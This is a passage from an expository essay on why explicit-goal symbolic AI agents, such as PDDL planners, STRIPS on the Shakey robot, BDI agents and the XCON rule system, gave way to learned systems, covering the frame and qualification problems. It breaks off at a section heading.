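# Why hand-built symbolic agents with explicit goals gave way to learned systems

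## What an explicit-goal symbolic agent is, and what replaced it

A symbolic agent is a computer program that works out what to do from statements about the world that people have written in a formal language. Some of these statements describe the present situation, others describe what each available action would change, and at least one, the goal, describes the situation the program should bring about. A goal is explicit when the program stores it as a separate item and checks states or actions against it. A thermostat has an explicit goal in this sense because it compares the room's temperature with a stored one, while a ball that reliably rolls to the bottom of a hill does not.

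Automated planning is the branch of AI that studies such agents most directly. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces it to about 1966 and the wish to give a wheeled robot called Shakey some autonomy. The Stanford Research Institute developed a planner called STRIPS for Shakey in 1971. STRIPS introduced a way of describing actions that planners still use in simplified form. The standard notation today is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) wrote its manual, *PDDL*, for a planning competition, so that researchers could run different planners on the same problems.

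### One delivery, written out

Suppose a company wants a truck to take a package from Paris to London. The *PDDL Tutorial* for PDDL4J, a software library for planning, works through a delivery from London to Paris in which each truck stays within one city and an aeroplane flies between the two. In a simpler version, one truck drives the whole way.

PDDL splits the job into two files. The domain file holds what is true of deliveries in general. It lists the predicates, which are templates for facts: `at` (something is at a place), `in` (a package is in a truck) and `road` (a road joins two places). It also contains the operators, which describe actions by their preconditions and effects. The operator for driving looks like this:

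```
(:action drive
  :parameters   (?t - truck ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect       (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

Words with a question mark are blanks. Before a truck can drive, it must be at the starting place, and a road must join that place to the destination. Afterwards the truck is at the destination and no longer at the start, and every fact not listed in the effects stays the same. The domain's other two operators are loading and unloading. Loading requires the truck and the package to be in the same place and puts the package in the truck; unloading reverses this. *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines* (2020) uses "action" for an operator whose blanks have been filled with particular objects. One `drive` operator therefore covers every journey the company could make.

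The operators are this agent's world model, which is what a system uses to predict the effects of its actions. A person who understands deliveries, or who has questioned people who do, wrote the whole model.

The problem file holds what is true of this one delivery:

```
(:objects truck1 - truck  package1 - package  paris london - place)
(:init    (at truck1 paris) (at package1 paris)
          (road paris london) (road london paris))
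(:goal    (at package1 london))
```

A dispatcher writes this part, or a program fills it in from the order book. The starting state has to be complete, because the planner treats any fact missing from it as false.

A classical planner then takes over. It is a program that searches for a sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal, given a complete and deterministic model. The simplest kind begins at the starting state, finds the actions whose preconditions hold, applies one, computes the new state and repeats. In Paris it has two options, loading the package or driving off without it. The shortest sequence that ends well has three steps:

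```
load   package1 truck1 paris
drive  truck1 paris london
unload package1 truck1 london
```

The method is attractive because no person had to write this plan. In Aiello and Georgievski's notation, a planning problem is a tuple ⟨F, O, I, G⟩ of facts, operators, initial state and goal. A sequence of actions is a plan if each action's preconditions hold when it is executed and the final state *s* contains every goal fact, that is, G ⊆ *s*. The tutorial's longer version, with an aeroplane and two packages, needs eleven steps. Its planner took 0.13 seconds, including 0.01 seconds for the search.

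The division of labour is less clean in practice. Ghallab and colleagues meant PDDL to express only the "physics" of a domain, not "advice" about which actions suit which goals. But they acknowledged that most planners needed such advice, and expected each research group to extend the notation in its own way to provide it. The model also rests on strong assumptions: each action has exactly one outcome, time is not explicitly represented, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it.

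### What the goal leaves open

The starting state is a full description, but the goal is a partial one. The example has six possible states, since the package can be in Paris, in London or in the truck, and the truck can be in either city. The goal holds in the two states where the package is in London, whether the truck is in London or Paris. A plan that adds an unnecessary return trip is longer than the three-step plan but equally valid.

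This openness is convenient because nobody has to describe the whole world to ask for one thing, but it leaves anything the author cares about and omits unprotected. In an example from the PDDL manual, a dictionary and a briefcase with a paycheck inside are at home, and the owner wants the briefcase and the dictionary at the office but the paycheck at home. The written goal therefore needs three facts. Without the one about the paycheck, the planner could put the dictionary in the briefcase and carry everything to the office, and that plan would still satisfy the goal.

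A symbolic agent's goals can also be stated only in the predicates defined in its domain file. These predicates are its goal vocabulary, and in the delivery example they are `at`, `in` and `road`. Nobody can ask this agent for delivery by Tuesday, or for a package that arrives dry, until someone adds the predicates and rewrites the operators to match. PDDL4J gives an industrial example from a factory that makes parts for medical equipment, where mobile robots carry trays of pieces between machines. To let the goal be "this tray is finished", the modellers defined a predicate for it and added a dummy action that makes the predicate true but corresponds to no machining step.

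### Agents that keep acting while the world changes

Classical planners assume that the world does not change during the search. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, were concerned with settings such as air traffic, where the wind can shift while a program is computing a plan or carrying it out. Their belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent picks plans from a hand-written library. For the delivery, its beliefs would include the truck's position and the state of the road, which incoming messages keep up to date. Its desires, or goals, would include the delivery, and its intentions would be the plans it has adopted but not finished. Each plan in the library has a trigger (a new order arrives), a condition (truck and package are at the same depot) and a body (load, drive, unload). The agent repeatedly reads new events, selects plans that match, carries out a step, and drops goals that it has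 achieved or can no longer achieve. If a message reports that the tunnel has closed, the agent can abandon the drive and adopt a plan that uses the ferry, provided the library contains one.

Whether a BDI agent has an explicit goal depends on the programming language. The survey *BDI Agent Architectures* (de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020) separates goals "to be" from goals "to do". A goal to be describes a state, much like a goal in PDDL, and languages such as GOAL and 2APL support it. A goal to do, the kind used in PRS, JACK and Jason, is a commitment to carry out some procedure. Most agent languages offer one kind or the other. *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, 2002) explains that without a description of its target state, an agent cannot check whether it has reached that state, whether the state has become impossible, or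 whether two of its goals conflict. If another courier has already taken the package to London, an agent with a procedural goal may still send the truck. The paper proposes a construct that combines a success condition, a set of plans and a failure condition. The agent keeps trying until one of the two conditions holds, even if a particular plan fails or finishes without achieving the goal.

### Three tests of an explicit goal

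Storing a goal separately is useful only if the stored goal serves some function, and there are three tests for this. A goal is readable if a person can read it, editable if changing it changes what the system pursues, and binding if the system's behaviour follows from it.

The PDDL goal does well on all three. Anyone who knows what `at` means can read `(at package1 london)`. To send the package to Lyon instead, the dispatcher changes one word of the goal, and the planner finds a new plan with the same operators, as long as the problem file lists Lyon and a road to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about knowledge in general: a program that keeps its facts in a separate component is easier to modify and can explain its conclusions. The goal is also binding, because a plan is by definition a sequence that ends in a goal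 state, so the planner can return nothing else. Teaching slides from ICAPS (2020), the main conference on automated planning, treat the goal as a function that returns true or false for every state.

However, this guarantee holds only in the planner's model of the world. The plan remains formally correct even if the real truck breaks down near Calais. A procedural BDI goal constrains behaviour even less. Someone can read its name and replace it with the name of another goal for which the library has plans, but the body of the plan determines the behaviour. A programmer could rewrite that body so that the truck leaves the package at a depot in Kent, and the goal would still be called "deliver to London".

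Now suppose the company trains a neural network to do the same job. The network takes in a description of the situation and outputs the next action. Training rewards it for packages that reach London and adjusts its internal numbers until more deliveries succeed. The reward defines a goal for the training process, but nobody can point to the numbers in the finished network that are the goal. Sending packages to Lyon means training again, unless the designers made the destination one of the network's inputs. People could then read and edit the destination, but the network might not act on it in situations unlike those it trained on. This problem is more acute for agents built on language models, because anyone can give them any goal they can express in English, such as "take the package to London", but nothing in the design guarantees that the agent will follow it.

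### The retreat and its alleged causes

The move from hand-written to learned systems took about four decades. Expert systems, which encoded specialists' knowledge as rules, boomed in the 1980s and lost favour around the end of that decade, as the XCON case shows in detail. In the 1990s, methods that estimate their parameters from data took over speech recognition and much of language processing. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, took over image recognition from 2012 and many other tasks soon after. Since about 2020, large language models have become general-purpose tools, and developers now build agents by giving these models instructions in ordinary sentences.

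Accounts of this retreat usually give four causes. The first is the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, the claim that symbolic systems are limited by getting knowledge into the program, not by reasoning with it. Someone has to find out from dispatchers how deliveries work, write it in a form a program can use (known as knowledge engineering), and revise it whenever the business changes. The second is a pair of difficulties in describing actions. The frame problem is how to state what a drive to London leaves unchanged without listing every non-effect, and the qualification problem is the impossibility of listing everything the drive needs in the real world, from fuel to the driver's passport. The third is brittleness, which is abrupt failure on cases just outside what the model's designers foresaw. The delivery agent will load a package that is too heavy for the truck, because no operator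 mentions weight. The fourth is poor scaling, because the number of possible actions and states grows much faster than the problem. Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million possible load actions for 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations.

"Retreat" describes the field as a whole but fits some parts of it badly. Planning is still an active research subject. *UniDomain* (2025) builds a PDDL domain from recordings of real robot demonstrations and uses the same definitions of operator, state and goal as the delivery example. *GenePlan* (2026) uses language models to produce PDDL plans that generalize. Research on BDI agents also continues, and *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) surveys attempts to add learned components to them. In *Agent programming in the cognitive era*, Bordini, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues (2020) contrast the claim that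 developers will train intelligent systems instead of programming them with the view that machine learning has limits and cannot support autonomous systems alone. Planners are also still in use. In the medical-equipment factory, staff once hard-coded every robot movement in a database, and a planner now does the scheduling. That account comes from the planner's developers, who give neither a date nor a figure for the gain.

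Each of the ten cases that follow tests one or two of the four causes. Shakey ran into the frame and qualification problems in a few rooms with a few boxes. XCON, which configured computer orders, was expensive to maintain because its rules had to be kept current. Cyc was an attempt, at enormous expense, to overcome brittleness by writing down common sense by hand. Logistics planners and airport agents went into service with hand-written models, which counts against the view that the four causes made hand-built systems unworkable. The International Planning Competition provides the best record of scaling. In the later cases, learned components replace some of the hand-written parts. MuZero, a game-playing program, learned its world model but kept the search. Some language models write the operators and leave the planning to a classical planner, and some robots plan towards a stated goal using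 a model they learned from video. Language-model agents go furthest, since they may have no separate model or planner, only a goal in plain words.

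## Shakey and STRIPS: the frame and qualification problems

Shakey, the robot for which the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) wrote STRIPS, was an electronics rack on wheels with a television camera, a range finder and touch-sensitive whiskers. It had no arm, so it could move things only by pushing them. SRI worked on it from 1966 to 1972. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) describes its surroundings as half a dozen rooms with large geometric blocks, which the team had painted so that a low-resolution camera could pick out their edges. Feigenbaum doubts that the robot travelled even a kilometre in total. *Shakey the robot* (Moravec, 1998) says that on a very good day it could plan and carry out a block-pushing task over a period of hours.

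*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of SRI's project reports, lists all 170 statements that the later version of the program stored about this world at the start of an experiment. They are written in first-order logic, the standard formal language for facts about objects and their relations, and cover doors, walls, boxes, camera settings and the probable error in the robot's estimate of its own position. The SRI team considered this model large compared with those of earlier problem-solving programs.

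### Add lists and delete lists

STRIPS splits an operator's effects into a delete list of facts that may stop being true and an add list of facts that become true. Nilsson's collection includes an operator for pushing a box through a doorway. In slightly tidied notation it is:

```
PUSHTHRU(b, d, r1, r2)     push object b through door d from room r1 to room r2
  precondition:  INROOM(b, r1), INROOM(ROBOT, r1), CONNECTS(d, r1, r2)
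  delete list:   INROOM(ROBOT, any room), INROOM(b, any room)
  add list:      INROOM(ROBOT, r2), INROOM(b, r2)
```

Suppose Shakey is in room R1, a box is in the adjacent room R2, and the goal is to have a box in R1. STRIPS tries to prove the goal from the current facts with a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical statements. The proof fails because the box is in the wrong room. STRIPS then searches for an operator whose add list contains the missing fact, and finds the one for pushing a box through a door. That operator requires Shakey to be in R2 with the box, so STRIPS makes this a subgoal and achieves it with the operator for going through a door. The finished plan is to go through the door to R2, then push the box through it into R1.

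After the first step, only Shakey's location has changed. The operator for going through a door does not mention the box or the other doors, so the planner carries facts about them over unchanged, as in the delivery example.

SRI adopted the convention because of a fault in an earlier program, a planner described by Cordell Green in 1969 that worked entirely by theorem proving. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) point out in *STRIPS*, a technical note written before the program was finished, that Green had to write special axioms for everything an action did not affect. One of them stated that an object stays where it is when the robot moves from one place to another. If a plan depended on box B staying where it was, the program might have to prove after every move that B had not moved.

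Fikes and Nilsson (1971) report that STRIPS easily found a four-step plan for gathering three boxes together. Green's program had managed only a simpler, two-step version. Three larger tasks each took STRIPS 66 to 123 seconds of computing. In one, it planned to push a box to a light switch, climb on the box and turn on the light, although the real Shakey could neither climb boxes nor operate switches. Theorem proving took 73% to 85% of the computing time on these tasks, even though STRIPS used it only to check facts within a single state.

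The extra axioms would not have been hard to write at this scale. The seven operators and eleven predicates in Fikes and Nilsson's experiment make 77 pairs, of which 16 are changes, so about 60 statements of non-effect would have been enough. The difficulty for Green's program was having to use such statements repeatedly in proofs. In a larger world, writing them becomes difficult too.

### Painting and moving

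Green's way of representing change came from McCarthy and Hayes (1969), *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted a program that decides what to do by inferring, in a formal language, that a strategy will achieve its goal. Their formalism, the situation calculus, lets formulas refer to situations. In the notation that later became usual, S0 is the starting situation and do(*a*, *s*) is the situation that results from doing action *a* in *s*. Every fact that can change takes a situation as its last argument, so Colour(A, red, S0) means that object A is red at the start.

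Murray Shanahan explains the difficulty with two formulas in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. With the situations written in, they are:

```
Colour(x, c, do(paint(x, c), s))
Position(x, p, do(move(x, p), s))
```

An object has colour *c* after someone paints it *c*, and it is at place *p* after someone moves it to *p*. Object A starts out red and in the house. Someone paints it blue, which leads to situation S1, and then moves it to the garden, which leads to S2. A should now be blue and in the garden. The first formula gives Colour(A, blue, S1) and the second gives Position(A, garden, S2), but neither formula connects colours in S1 with colours in S2. Both are consistent with a world in which moving an object turns it green, so no theorem prover can derive from them that A is still blue.

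The obvious remedy is to add the missing connections:

```
Colour(x, c, s)   → Colour(x, c, do(move(x, p), s))
Position(x, p, s) → Position(x, p, do(paint(x, c), s))
```

These are frame axioms, and with them the expected conclusion follows. But they cover only the object being moved or painted. If there is a second object, B, the author must also state that painting A does not change B's colour.

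Suppose a domain has 100 actions and 1,000 properties, which makes 100,000 action-property pairs. If each action changes five properties, 500 of the pairs are effects and the other 99,500 each need a frame axiom. Each new action would need another 995. The frame problem, in its original technical sense, is how to avoid writing all these axioms.

### Circumscription and the Yale shooting problem

People seem to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is some reason to think otherwise. Logicians call this the common-sense law of inertia. Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that a new statement never cancels an old conclusion, so it cannot express this law. If the author later adds that moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour, the frame axiom still implies the old colour while the new statement implies the new one, which is a contradiction.

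McCarthy's remedy was circumscription. The author writes the law of inertia with an escape clause:

```
Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬Ab(colour, x, a, s) → Colour(x, c, do(a, s))
```

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and Ab means that action *a* is abnormal in situation *s* with respect to the colour of *x*. If *x* has colour *c* and nothing abnormal happens, it keeps that colour. This rule is not enough by itself, because a theorem prover cannot show that nothing abnormal has happened. Circumscription adds the assumption that as little as possible is abnormal. In logic, a model is one complete way the world could be that satisfies all the axioms. A model is minimal if no other model lacks some of its abnormalities without adding new ones. The conclusions of circumscription are the statements that are true in every minimal model. In the painting story, a model in which A turns green during the move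 contains an abnormality that no axiom requires. Given that an object has one colour and one position at a time, every minimal model of these two steps ends with a blue A in the garden.

In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, of Yale, showed that this idea can give the wrong answer in a very simple case. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man whom later writers usually call Fred. The axioms are that Fred is alive at the start, that loading a gun makes it loaded, and that firing a loaded gun at Fred kills him. The law of inertia applies both to Fred's being alive and to the gun's being loaded. Two models are minimal:

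| Situation | Expected model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | gun loaded, Fred alive | gun loaded, Fred alive |
| After waiting | gun loaded, Fred alive | gun unloaded, Fred alive |
| After firing | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| Abnormality | Fred's life ends at the shot | the gun becomes unloaded during the wait |

In the unwanted model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait although nobody touches it. This adds one abnormality but avoids another, because firing an unloaded gun does not kill Fred. Neither model's abnormalities are a subset of the other's, so circumscription does not favor the expected model. It supports only the conclusion that either Fred is dead or the gun became unloaded during the wait.

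The painting story has the same flaw in its intermediate situation. In one of its minimal models, painting A also moves it into the garden, so the later move changes nothing and the final situation is correct by luck.

Yoav Shoham proposed preferring models in which changes happen as late as possible. That keeps the gun loaded until the shot and gives the right answer, that Fred dies. Henry Kautz countered with the example of someone who parks a car, comes back days later and finds it gone. Shoham's rule implies that the car was stolen just before the owner returned, which nothing in the story supports. McDermott published a broader attack on formalising common sense in the same year as the shooting problem.

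### One axiom for each property

Raymond Reiter published a solution in 1991 that needs no minimising of events. The author of the model assumes that she has listed every way in which a property can change, and then writes a single successor-state axiom for that property. For a property F, the general form is:

```
F(x, do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ ( F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s) )
```

The letters *x*, *a* and *s* stand for any object, action and situation, and do(*a*, *s*) is the situation after the action. The sign ↔ means "if and only if" and ∨ means "or". The author fills in the conditions γ⁺, under which the action makes F true, and γ⁻, under which it makes F false. So F is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false.

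For colour, the axiom becomes:

```
Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ↔ a = paint(x, c)
                         ∨ ( Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d ( a = paint(x, d) ∧ d ≠ c ) )
```

The part beginning with ∃*d* means "there is some colour *d*, different from *c*, such that the action was painting *x* that colour". Suppose we want to know whether A is blue in S2, and the action that led to S2 was moving A to the garden. The first option fails because the action did not paint A blue. The second option holds because A was blue in S1, having just been painted, and the move did not paint it another colour. A is therefore blue in S2. The same axiom makes A stop being red when someone paints it another colour, and leaves B's colour unchanged when someone paints A.

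With one axiom for each property, the domain with 100 actions needs 1,000 axioms instead of 99,500 frame axioms and 500 effect axioms. The 500 effects remain as clauses inside the 1,000 axioms. The author also has to state that actions with different names are different actions, and still has to write a precondition for each of the 100 actions. Adding an action that changes five properties now means editing five axioms.

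Reiter's two conditions contain the same information as the STRIPS add and delete lists, grouped by property instead of by action. Their advantage over STRIPS is that they stay within ordinary logic, so a program can draw conclusions from a partial description of the starting situation (A is either red or green, say), where a classical planner needs a complete one. However, the axiom's author must assume that the list of causes is complete. The logic does not check this, and the axiom is false if the author forgets a cause, such as a pot of paint.

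In his title, Reiter called this a simple solution "sometimes", and the simple version does not cover an action's indirect effects. A full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes and continuous change. Shanahan, who wrote a book on the subject, says there are several adequate solutions and calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved". The technical problem is therefore a weak explanation for the retreat from symbolic agents, since planners had a practical workaround in 1971 and logicians had respectable solutions by the 1990s.

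### Spoons, fridgeons and relevance

The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of actions. In Shanahan's example, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, and a spoon resting in the cup moves with it. If the effects listed for "take cup" cover only the cup, the robot will still believe that the spoon is in the cupboard.

Fikes and Nilsson met a version of this problem with Shakey. The program could derive from the positions of two boxes that they were next to each other, and it stored the derived fact. When Shakey pushed one box away, the program had to remove that fact too. Fikes and Nilsson divided predicates into primitive ones, such as position, and derived ones, such as adjacency, and attached to each derived fact the primitive facts that supported it. Before using a derived fact, the program checked that its supports were still in the model. Other authors avoid the problem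 by choosing their predicates carefully. In the delivery example, a package on board is `in` the truck and not `at` any city, so the program doesn't need to update the package when the truck moves. Both methods work when the author knows in advance which facts depend on which.

Philosophers understood the frame problem more broadly. Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs about the world can keep them roughly accurate when it acts. Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to re-examine after an action. A robot could easily check every entry in a small database after each action, but this would be infeasible if it had as many beliefs as a person.

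McDermott's answer was the "sleeping dog" strategy of updating the facts that an action is known to change and leaving the rest alone. STRIPS already did this. Fikes and Nilsson stored a single copy of all the formulas and represented each new state as two short lists, one of facts to remove from the original and one of facts to add to it. They justified this by noting that most formulas in Shakey's world describe rooms, walls and doors, which do not change.

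Fodor objected that this leaves the hard part unsolved, because something must determine that the remaining beliefs are unaffected before the robot can safely leave them alone. He called this "Hamlet's problem", the problem of when to stop thinking. Telling the robot to consider only what is relevant does not solve it, because relevance depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, the important result of removing the cup is that it can now be filled, but if the robot is cleaning the cupboard, the important result is a bare patch of shelf. Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules for deciding relevance lead to a regress. To apply a rule about what is relevant in a context, a program must first recognise the context. It can do so only from relevant features, and which features are relevant depends on a wider context.

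McDermott replied that people also fail to foresee the consequences of their actions, even when they have all the information they need, as novices at chess often do. A reasoner with limited time has to stop somewhere, and doing so is not irrational. This answers the demand for perfect revision of beliefs but, as Fodor pointed out, does not explain where a reasoner should stop. A robot that stopped in the wrong place would miss things that no person would miss.

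For systems like Shakey or the delivery planner, the philosophers' problem hardly arises, because the author fixes in advance every fact that could be relevant. Dreyfus thought this was why symbolic AI had succeeded only in narrow domains such as chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry grants that his and Fodor's objections do not apply to researchers who only want useful programs. They do apply to anyone who hopes to extend such a program step by step until it has general common sense.

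Fodor also questioned the law of inertia, which holds that most actions leave most things unchanged. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" at any moment when his fridge is switched on. Turning on the fridge therefore changes every particle in the universe, and the law no longer holds. Shanahan observes that this is no difficulty for logic, because Reiter's method would deal with fridgeons in one line: a particle is a fridgeon after an action if the action was switching on the fridge, or if it was one already and the action was not switching off the fridge. The example shows, however, that inertia is true only relative to a choice of predicates. People who build planning models choose sensible predicates without thinking about it, and nobody has stated a principle for choosing them.

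### McCarthy's rowboat

The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every precondition for an action. McCarthy's example, from his 1980 paper on circumscription, is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. One could add that the boat must not leak or be chained to the jetty, and that the rower must be strong enough for the current. A program could almost never apply a rule written to cover everything, because it would have to establish every condition before setting out, and somebody could still think of another.

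The qualification problem differs in kind from the frame problem. Frame axioms are numerous but finite once the actions and properties are fixed, and Reiter found a compact way to write them. Preconditions have no such limit, because each new one may involve a property for which the model has no predicate, such as whether the river has frozen.

Default reasoning gives a partial answer. The author lists a few preconditions and adds one more, that nothing else is abnormal about the boat. Circumscription then lets a program conclude that the boat will work unless it has evidence to the contrary. McCarthy also applied it to the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, who must cross a river in a boat that holds two. Walking to a bridge half a mile upstream does not solve the puzzle, and circumscription gives a formal reason to exclude bridges that nobody has mentioned.

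Suppose the boat does not move. The program can infer that something about the boat was abnormal, but not what, because the single predicate "abnormal" covers every unlisted cause. If a chain is holding the boat and the model has no predicate for chains, the program cannot infer that it should look for one.

Shakey's experiments show both the value and the limits of defaults. In one, which the SRI team planned and later carried out and filmed, Shakey had to block a doorway with a particular box. Its first route led through a room whose contents the model marked as unknown, and the experimenters placed an extra box in front of the door it needed. A camera routine detected the obstruction and added it to the model as a new box blocking the door. The routine also recorded the box as pushable, which the team called "perhaps optimistically" done. PLANEX, the program that supervised the execution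 of plans, then found that the same general plan would work by way of another room.

This recovery was possible because the team had thought of blocked doors. The model had a predicate for them, the operator for going through a door listed it as a precondition, and a camera routine could test it. The team had also told the program that only one room had unknown contents. In the other rooms, the routine that ran after a collision photographed a landmark, such as a door frame, and corrected the robot's estimate of its position, without looking for a new object. If somebody had left a box in one of those rooms, the program would have treated a collision with it as a navigation error.

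A wrong default can be just as hard to fix. If the extra box had been too heavy to push, and no routine had corrected the entry that listed it as pushable, the conditions for pushing it would still have appeared to hold. PLANEX always chose the latest step in the plan whose conditions appeared to hold, so it would have called for the same push again.

The qualification problem is therefore more likely than the frame problem to have been a lasting cause of the retreat. Reiter's axioms do not help with it, and they require the same kind of foresight, because whoever writes them has to know every way a property can change.

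### Robots without a model, and models that nobody wrote

Rodney Brooks, at MIT, avoided the frame problem by building robots that stored no description of the world for a program to keep up to date. Layers of simple controllers connected their sensors to their motors. Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory in the 1980s, collected drinks cans from offices. Its fingers closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between them. It kept no record of where the cans were, so it never had to work out which records to revise. The philosopher Michael Wheeler regards Brooks's approach as the right direction for AI. Dreyfus agreed only in part, writing that such robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they respond to a few fixed features of their surroundings and cannot adjust when the significance of those features changes. Herbert also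 stored no goal of collecting cans that anyone could read or edit. To make it collect cups instead, an engineer would have had to rebuild some of its controllers.

A neural network that learns to predict the next state from the current state and an action does have a world model. Nobody writes frame axioms for it, so it has to learn from examples what each action leaves unchanged. Engineers often make the network output only the change, which they add to the current state. An output of zero then means that nothing changes, which is a numerical version of the STRIPS convention. But the outputs are rarely exactly zero, so the predicted state of an untouched object may drift slightly at each step, and the drift adds up over a long plan. A STRIPS planner doesn't have this problem because it copies the old fact.

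Fodor's point about predicates also applies to learned models. When Shakey turned its camera, nearly every pixel in the image changed although nothing in the room had moved, so the law of inertia is false for pixels. A network that predicts well from images has to find internal features that mostly stay the same. Shakey's designers had chosen such features by hand when they described its world in terms of rooms and boxes.

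Some philosophers argue that the wider problem also affects neural networks. Pim Haselager and J. F. H. van Rappard (1998) doubted that networks could store and process structured knowledge on a realistic scale, and concluded that the frame problem was as serious for networks as for classical AI. Richard Samuels (2010) defended classical AI by arguing that some problems of relevance are hard research questions for any theory of the mind, and so are not a special objection to symbolic AI.

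Large language models weaken the case of Haselager and van Rappard, at least on scale. A current model asked about lifting a cup with a spoon in it will usually account for the spoon, without anyone having written a rule about spoons. It may not do this reliably. Freda Shi and colleagues found in 2023 that adding one irrelevant sentence to a school arithmetic problem greatly reduced the accuracy of the models of that time. The result sets no limit on later models, but it shows that a system can have an enormous store of knowledge and still misjudge what is relevant to a question. Dreyfus's regress was an argument against writing rules for relevance, so it does not apply to a system that learns relevance from examples. However, engineers then have no rule to inspect when the system goes wrong.

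Learning helps more clearly with the qualification problem, but only partly. A network trained on thousands of recorded river crossings can learn that oars, currents and leaks matter without having a name for any of them, and it may well cover more conditions than an author would think to list. But it cannot learn that a condition matters if the condition never varied in the recordings. If every recorded boat had its drain plug in place, the network is likely to predict a successful crossing without one. Language models that write operators also leave out preconditions. An engineer who has watched the boat sink can add the plug to a written operator in one line, but to correct a network she has to record crossings that fail because the plug is missing and train it again.

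## XCON: the cost of acquiring and maintaining rules

XCON shows how much work it takes to add to a written model one line at a time when a business needs thousands of additions. Starting in January 1980, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then a large American computer maker, used the program to configure customers' orders. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott of the previous section) developed it under the name R1. XCON was a rule system, not a planner, but DEC and Carnegie Mellon published unusually good records of how much knowledge it needed and how people supplied it.

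### Configuring an order by matching rules

DEC let customers choose parts individually, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. An order for a VAX-11/780 minicomputer typically had about 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives, controllers and cables. Some orders lacked essential parts or included incompatible ones. Staff called technical editors checked each order and drew the diagrams that technicians used to assemble the machine. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this job with conventional programs.

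*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a program with three stores. A database held about eight properties for each of the 420 components that DEC supported. A working memory held the order, the partly finished configuration and the name of the current subtask. A rule memory held the if-then rules. On each cycle, an interpreter chose a rule whose conditions all matched the working memory and carried out its actions. These changed the working memory, so different rules matched on the next cycle. If several rules matched at once, the interpreter usually preferred the most specific.

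One rule concerns the Unibus, the channel that linked peripheral devices to the processor, and its backplanes, the slotted boards into which modules plug. Somewhat simplified, it reads:

```
IF    the current subtask is placing Unibus modules
 and  the next module to place connects a group of terminals
 and  that module has no panel space yet
 and  a suitable backplane has enough free slots
THEN  switch to the subtask of checking panel space
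```

In DEC's tests, XCON took an average of 1,056 steps to configure an order, each applying one rule. About three rules on average could follow any given rule, so exploring every possible sequence would have been far too slow. XCON hardly searched, because its rules' conditions were detailed enough that a matching rule was nearly always the right next step. The exception was putting Unibus modules in order, for which it sometimes tried several sequences.

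XCON's rules had to specify when a step was the right one, whereas a PDDL operator specifies only when an action is possible. The rules therefore consisted largely of advice about which step to choose, and people had to write all of it.

XCON also had no explicit goal. McDermott had expected to need rules that tested whether each subtask had reached its goal, but found that a subtask was finished when its rules no longer matched. A later version dropped about 100 such tests. The program's purpose was therefore spread across its rules, which made it harder to edit. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that XCON always added missing parts to incomplete orders. His plant preferred to assemble what the customer had ordered and ask about the rest. Changing this took about 50 new rules and a little under a month of one person's work.

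### Getting the knowledge out of the experts

McDermott started in December 1978 with two configuration manuals and a few days of tutoring from Dick Caruso, a DEC engineer who had already divided the task into subtasks. By April 1979 he had spent about three person-months on a prototype of about 250 rules, which configured simple orders correctly. In *The Formative Years*, his 1981 history of the project, McDermott recalls guessing that the prototype contained half the knowledge it needed. By September it had 750 rules.

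Most new rules were added to correct mistakes. McDermott ran the program on real orders and showed the results to DEC's configuration experts. When an expert objected, McDermott and the expert found the rule responsible and worked out what was wrong with its conditions. McDermott then changed the rule or split it into two. For example, if a rule put a disk drive in the first free cabinet and an expert pointed out that one heavy model had to go at the bottom, McDermott would write one rule for heavy drives and another for the rest. A single objection usually led to several rules, because it reminded the expert of related cases.

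McDermott concluded that experts could apparently supply much of this knowledge only after seeing a mistake that revealed the gap. For two subtasks, they swore they had told him everything, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures. They were wrong, and he later replaced the procedures with about 25 rules. Even the plain facts about components took three person-months to collect because DEC did not keep them in one place.

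In the autumn of 1979, six experts checked the program's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to correct. Developing the program to this point had taken a little less than one person-year, so acquiring the initial knowledge required only modest effort. McDermott doubted that conventional programming could have done the job nearly as quickly.

But the 50 orders were a tiny sample of what customers could ask for. Between May and December 1980, DEC's plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes were fairly evenly divided between wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in entering the order, and misunderstandings by the person filing the report. The first three were faults in XCON's knowledge, and they affected roughly a quarter of orders. People at DEC had expected XCON to configure at least 90% of orders correctly.

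### Rules, orders and savings

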